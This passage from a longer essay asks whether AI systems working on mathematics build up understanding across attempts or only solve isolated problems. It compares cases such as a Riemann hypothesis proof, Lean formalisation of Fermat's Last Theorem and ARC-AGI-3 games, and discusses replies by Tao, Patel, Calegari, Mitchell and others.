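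The tester would also need to try several time limits. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task and either kept its work from earlier tasks or started without it. With longer limits, the earlier work gave the model a bigger head start but made less difference to the final result, apparently because the runs without it had time to catch up. A two-hour test could therefore show a clear benefit from earlier work that would have mostly disappeared by the eighth hour.

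Each version would need several runs, because Li and colleagues found that an agent's performance varies substantially from run to run. That would be a lot of work for tasks like Epoch's, where people have to grade every draft by hand.

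## What the cases share, and the replies that reject the distinction

The table compares the nine cases on the four signs. "Likely" means that the record suggests a sign is present, but nobody has made the comparison that would establish it.

| Case | Retention | Reuse | Useful partial progress | Adaptation | Where anything learned was held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős sweeps and OpenAI's October release | Untested | Untested | Yes, above all the quasi-Riemann theorem | One selected run | Context, plus notes in DeepMind's agent |
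| Agent teams on the zeta function and Navier–Stokes | Yes, within each search | Likely | Yes on the zeta function, unclear on Navier–Stokes | Yes on the zeta function, unclear on Navier–Stokes | External record, plus researchers on Navier–Stokes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Yes | Likely | Yes, along a published route | Yes, but with no known false objections | External record |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Likely | Likely | Yes | Likely | Alpöge and an external record, in unknown shares |
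| Later work on the Riemann proof | Yes, as Lean code | Likely | Yes | Untested | External record and, in part, people |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes | Yes | Untestable, since designers set the levels | Yes | Context, sometimes files |
| Conversation | Mixed | Helps in programming, often hurts elsewhere | Some, by mathematicians' own accounts | Weak | Context and people |
| Lessons carried between tasks | Yes, but limited | Yes on similar tasks, little after a change | Little evidence | Weak after a change | Context or external record |
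| Longer research runs | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only of code | Yes, mostly working code | Mixed | Files and context |

The last column of the table never lists a model's weights. Systems kept only text that they or another model could read later, or a person remembered the work. The only possible exception is the Navier–Stokes search, if traces of Alpöge and Buckmaster's sessions reached the model through training. So Tao was right that working on a problem leaves the model unchanged. But reuse, useful partial progress and adaptation don't require new weights, and the table has examples of each.

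The best-controlled experiments involve the least mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, testers ran the same model on the same games with and without its earlier reasoning. The zeta function search, the Fermat proof and the Riemann proof look much more like building up understanding, but nobody has repeated any of them without the record of earlier work. One likely reason is that a single search can cost millions of dollars. Another is that new models will probably have the published proofs in their training data, so a fair repeat would need the original model.

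Systems built on their earlier work most reliably when something outside the model checked each step. Lean checked the Fermat agents' work, and reaching the next level showed that the game players had succeeded. When a model had to judge its own work, as in Epoch AI's research tasks, it often kept a poor first attempt. Storing earlier work therefore seems to be a smaller problem than judging it, because a model with a perfect record of its drafts still has to recognize the bad ones.

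People also partly directed the most ambitious searches. The Fermat agents mostly directed themselves, but they had a published proof to follow. No AI system in the nine cases worked for weeks towards an unknown proof without human direction.

### Breadth in place of depth

Patel replied to Tao's description of the jumping machines that nobody can make a million copies of Tao and give each one a different problem, a million dollars' worth of computing and a hundred years to think. People could do this with an AI system at Tao's level, and could do a weaker version of it before then. Even a system that could solve only the easier problems could still solve all of them. Patel therefore thought that AI which merely matched human intelligence would be far more powerful than human intelligence is now.

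This assumes that many problems are within reach at any given level and worth solving. It also requires something other than copying to raise the level, because copies of a machine that jumps two metres can't jump any higher.

Tao agreed with most of it. He said AI tools excel at breadth and human experts at depth, and science concentrates on depth because people can't do breadth. He wanted mathematicians to draw up very broad classes of problems and let AI make the easy observations across a new field. Human experts would then work on the "islands of difficulty" that remained. In March he expected people to be needed for that work for a good while, and guessed that hybrids of people and AI would "dominate mathematics for a lot longer".

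OpenAI's October release is the closest thing so far to Patel's scenario, since one model attempted about 4,000 problems. The results favour Patel more than Tao's remarks in March would have suggested, because the solved problems included Unique Games, which was hard by any standard. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, called the release a watershed with "some tremendous ideas". But he also wrote that it had made "barely a dent" on functoriality and reciprocity, the general problems at the centre of the Langlands programme.

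Nineteen days later, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that draws heavily on that programme. The proof uses the theory but does not settle those general problems, so Calegari's observation still holds. Calegari added that even solving every problem in the Langlands programme would not "solve" number theory, any more than the periodic table solved chemistry. If he is right, a result's depth depends partly on which questions it lets people ask next, and even a long list of solved problems is a poor measure of depth.

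Breadth can turn into depth if the attempts inform one another. A million copies of an AI system may solve a problem that is too hard for any one of them, but only if they share their findings. Patel's reply therefore works best in combination with an external record.

### Many small jumps and a record of them

One could argue that building up understanding consists of solving small problems and keeping each result as a starting point for the next. On this view, an AI system that solves isolated problems already builds up understanding if it has a file recording its results, and it makes no sense to judge the system without that file.

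Tao's hopes for mathematics partly support this argument. According to Quanta Magazine, he predicted on a panel in November 2014 that mathematicians might one day collaborate with hundreds of others and have computers check the results. Perhaps nobody on such a project would hold the whole argument in their head, but the project would still make progress. In an October interview for the video series Numberphile, which McBurnett quotes, Tao said that mathematics was entering "an industrial era". McBurnett compares this to particle physics, where a single experiment can have thousands of authors.

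A record of completed steps could reduce the number of tries a proof takes. Suppose a proof needs *k* steps, and each try at a step succeeds with probability *p*, say 10%. A machine without a record starts over after every failure, so it has to get all *k* steps right in a row, which takes (1 − *pᵏ*)/((1 − *p*)*pᵏ*) tries on average. A machine that saves each completed step needs only *k*/*p* tries on average.

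| Steps in the proof | Average tries without a record | Average tries with a record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 30 |
| 5 | 111,110 | 50 |
| 10 | About 11 billion | 100 |

With a record, the same weak jumper can finish proofs that would otherwise be hopeless. But the figures in the table hold only if the machine can tell which steps are worth saving. Suppose every ten tries produce ten true lemmas, only one of which helps with the proof, and the machine can't tell which. To cover every possibility in a three-step proof, it would have to make 10 tries at the first step, 100 from the first ten lemmas and 1,000 from the next hundred. That is 1,110 tries, exactly as many as the machine without a record needs on average.

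The Fermat proof is the best case for judging the system as a whole, because its agents used nearly every theorem they posted. However, they had a published proof from which they could tell roughly which lemmas they needed. DeepMind's agent had no such guide on the Erdős problems, and its most promising-looking drafts often hid the whole difficulty in a single lemma. The zeta function search falls in between, since its coordinator recognised the value of a saved finding, but only after a long delay.

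Anyone who judges the whole system also has to decide where it ends. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, pointed out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. He still called the results "an achievement, full stop". Human mathematicians start from the literature too, so relying on earlier work doesn't count against AI in particular. But if the system includes everything it reads and everyone who steers it, showing that it builds up understanding reveals little about what the model contributes. A removal test can help isolate that contribution by taking away the notes, the literature or the human adviser one at a time to see what the system can still do.

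### People forget too

Tao blogs partly because he forgets his own arguments. "I remember remembering it, but I can't reconstruct my arguments", he told Patel. If Tao has learned an argument that he can now recover only by rereading his blog, it seems unfair to say a model hasn't learned one that it can recover only from a file.

People and models also waste notes in much the same way. Idrissi had years of entries marked as interesting for later, and says that putting them off was a poor research plan. In the zeta function search, the coordinator read 106 saved ideas and learned little from them except what to avoid.

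The best answer to this reply is that people seldom forget completely. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory by how much faster he could relearn a list than he had first learned it. If someone takes ten hours to understand an argument and four hours to understand it again a year later, the saving is 60%, even if they could not recall any of it beforehand. A model that starts a new session without a record of the earlier one should take as long as it did the first time, so its saving is zero.

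What people retain may also be the part they can't write down. Tao learned to think somewhat like Bourgain by struggling through his papers, and he couldn't have passed that on by giving someone his annotated copies. The experiments on memory suggest that this matters, because the agents seem to have retained facts about a particular database better than any general skill with databases.

In one exception, a Fermat agent recognised that an earlier proof contained the argument it needed for a different result. The old proof was in the record, but the agent could not have learned from the record that the two problems were alike. Its ability to see the likeness presumably came from its training. A model begins every session with far more general skill than any person has, so it may have less need to gain skill from each problem.

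Tao's blog therefore makes it hard to argue that a system can't be learning if it depends on notes, but it doesn't show that notes can replace everything a person retains without them.

### Retraining as a slow memory

The weights stay the same between sessions but change with each new model. One could treat successive versions of Claude, for example, as a single learner that studies its past work every few months. Mathematics works rather like this, since mathematicians die and their successors start from textbooks.

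This counts as accumulation only if developers train on the earlier work and the next model improves because of it. Tao partly accepted this in March, when he guessed that one piece of work might make up 0.001% of the next generation's training data. In a training set of ten trillion tokens (a round number for illustration), that would be 100 million tokens, about three times the output of Claude's two runs on the zeta function. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced on Navier–Stokes would make up 1.3%. Tao's guess could therefore be much too low for a large search if a developer used all the output, though the developer might discard nearly all of it.

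Older AI systems show that learning can accumulate in weights. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against versions of itself, and each round of training built on the last. But every game of Go ends with a winner, which gave the program a clear result to learn from. A failed attempt at a proof has no score that separates its good ideas from its bad ones, and a developer who keeps only finished proofs will lose the good ideas in the failed attempts.

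The rapid rise in AI results during 2026 doesn't settle whether retraining accumulates in this sense. Newer models may have learned from their predecessors' work on similar problems, or they may just have had more computing power and better training methods. In one of Epoch AI's tests, models that had probably seen a recent paper on a training method still couldn't match its results when they had to produce such a method themselves. This gives some reason for doubt, since a model evidently can't always use a result that was in its training data.

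Retraining also depends on the available training data, which is changing. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge's release alone likely contained more Lean code than people had ever written. A model trained on all of it would learn mostly from repetitive first drafts with almost no comments.

AI may also do some of the rewriting, since Claude has already helped to shorten the proof drastically. But compressing a proof is easier than finding its natural place in a theory. In his August essay, Tao called this last stage the least suited to optimisation by AI.

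A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on its failed attempts at some problems and another copy on the same amount of unrelated mathematics. If the first copy did better on new problems of the same kind, it would have learned something from the failures. Nobody has published such a test for problems as hard as those in October's release.

### Whether the process matters if the results keep coming

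Many people would say that none of this matters as long as AI keeps proving deeper theorems. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász comes close to that view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He argues that mathematicians shouldn't preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working, and that the aim is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He still cares what happens after a proof, because his aim includes understanding, but he sees no reason to insist on one way of reaching that understanding.

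Others think the existing results are evidence enough. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, wrote that the AI systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas", well beyond fast calculation. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on November as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He compares it to Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee, which at first baffled expert commentators.

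An obvious objection is that AI systems may be solving famous problems that happen to suit them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the Riemann hypothesis rules this out because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. That is a good answer to the charge that the example was selected after the fact, but the problem may still have suited AI unusually well.

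Tao told Patel that in mathematics the process is often more important than the problem, because people use problems to train their intuition about what is true and what they can hope to prove. He compared this to software. Programmers had told him that AI could write the first version of a tool, but that fitting it into everything else took continual work. Someone who never wrote the code may lack the skills to maintain it. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) goes further and argues that "understanding and utility are inseparable". He thinks people can't simply ask for the answers they need, because without understanding they don't know what to ask.

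Tao illustrates the point with one of his stories from the history of astronomy. Kepler fitted his third law to about six data points. Johann Bode later fitted another formula to the planets' distances from the Sun. It predicted a missing planet between Mars and Jupiter, and astronomers then discovered Uranus and Ceres at the distances it gave. But Neptune was far from its predicted distance. Bode's formula had looked as good as Kepler's law for decades, and only Newton's explanation showed why Kepler's law holds. Mathematicians constantly rely on guesses about which theorem to try next, and these guesses can fail as Bode's formula did, even though a theorem that Lean has checked can't.

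Cohn and Tao are mostly concerned with what people understand, but the distinction between climbing and jumping also matters to someone who cares only about results. If two AI systems have solved exactly the same problems this year, one that climbs will go on to solve more, while one that jumps will stop once it has tried everything within reach, and people will have to wait for a better model. The contest over elliptic curves, in which people overtook Claude after its two quick records, may be a small example of jumping.

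Forecasts that don't account for the process can change sharply. After the Riemann proof, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle whether P equals NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

Better tests of results won't settle the question either. First Proof, an independent project that Tao describes in his August essay, provides the kind of standard problem set he had wanted in March. Mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online, and experts referee the answers. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. This is strong evidence of what the systems can solve, but the referees grade finished solutions, so a system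 that built up understanding would get the same marks as one that only solved the isolated problem.

### Who still sees a difference in kind

Tao has conceded a good deal about how hard a problem AI systems can solve. He had planned a lecture called "Machine Assisted Proof" for May, but by the time he gave it in October, he had changed it significantly in response to events and retitled it "Math 2.0". In his August essay, he sets capability aside and complains that current AI tools are "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", particularly when a company keeps a model's workings secret. Human authors can describe their false starts, which helps others absorb a result. Unlike his complaint in March, this one would apply even to a machine that could build up understanding.

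De Toffoli and Duede want proofs that people can grasp and share, so in their view no improvement in the machines' working methods would remove the difference. They acknowledge that human proofs are "saturated with tacit assumptions and gaps". A system could accumulate lemmas in Lean for years and still fail their standard if nobody could follow the result. Their argument is therefore compatible with AI building on its own work, because it concerns the purpose of that work.

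Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Quanta Magazine's July 2026 podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that AI systems learn and reason very differently from people. Five years earlier, she had described a program that mastered an Atari game but had to start learning again if someone moved the paddle up a few pixels. She no longer knows how to apply that test, because it is hard to say what counts as transferring a skill to something new when a model has been "trained on everything".

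Mitchell does consider it creative when a model finds a connection between two fields that works, as in the unit distance proof. But it reminded her of an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong approaches the newer models had tried and how they had identified the right one.

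Anthropic's logs of the zeta function search, published weeks later, are a partial answer. The search followed a great many wrong paths, and other instances of Claude did most of the sorting that Lenat's program had left to a person. That difference is real, but it leaves open whether Claude's reasoning resembles a mathematician's.

Mitchell also retold the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it failed when it couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. It had been reading people's faces to find out when to stop.

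Alpöge could not have given away the Riemann proof this way, because he didn't know it. He could still have told Claude, through his choices and his enthusiasm, which of its many suggestions deserved more work. To find out how much this mattered, a tester could adapt Pfungst's method: give Claude a partner who sounds as enthusiastic as Alpöge but picks among its suggestions at random, and see how far Claude gets.
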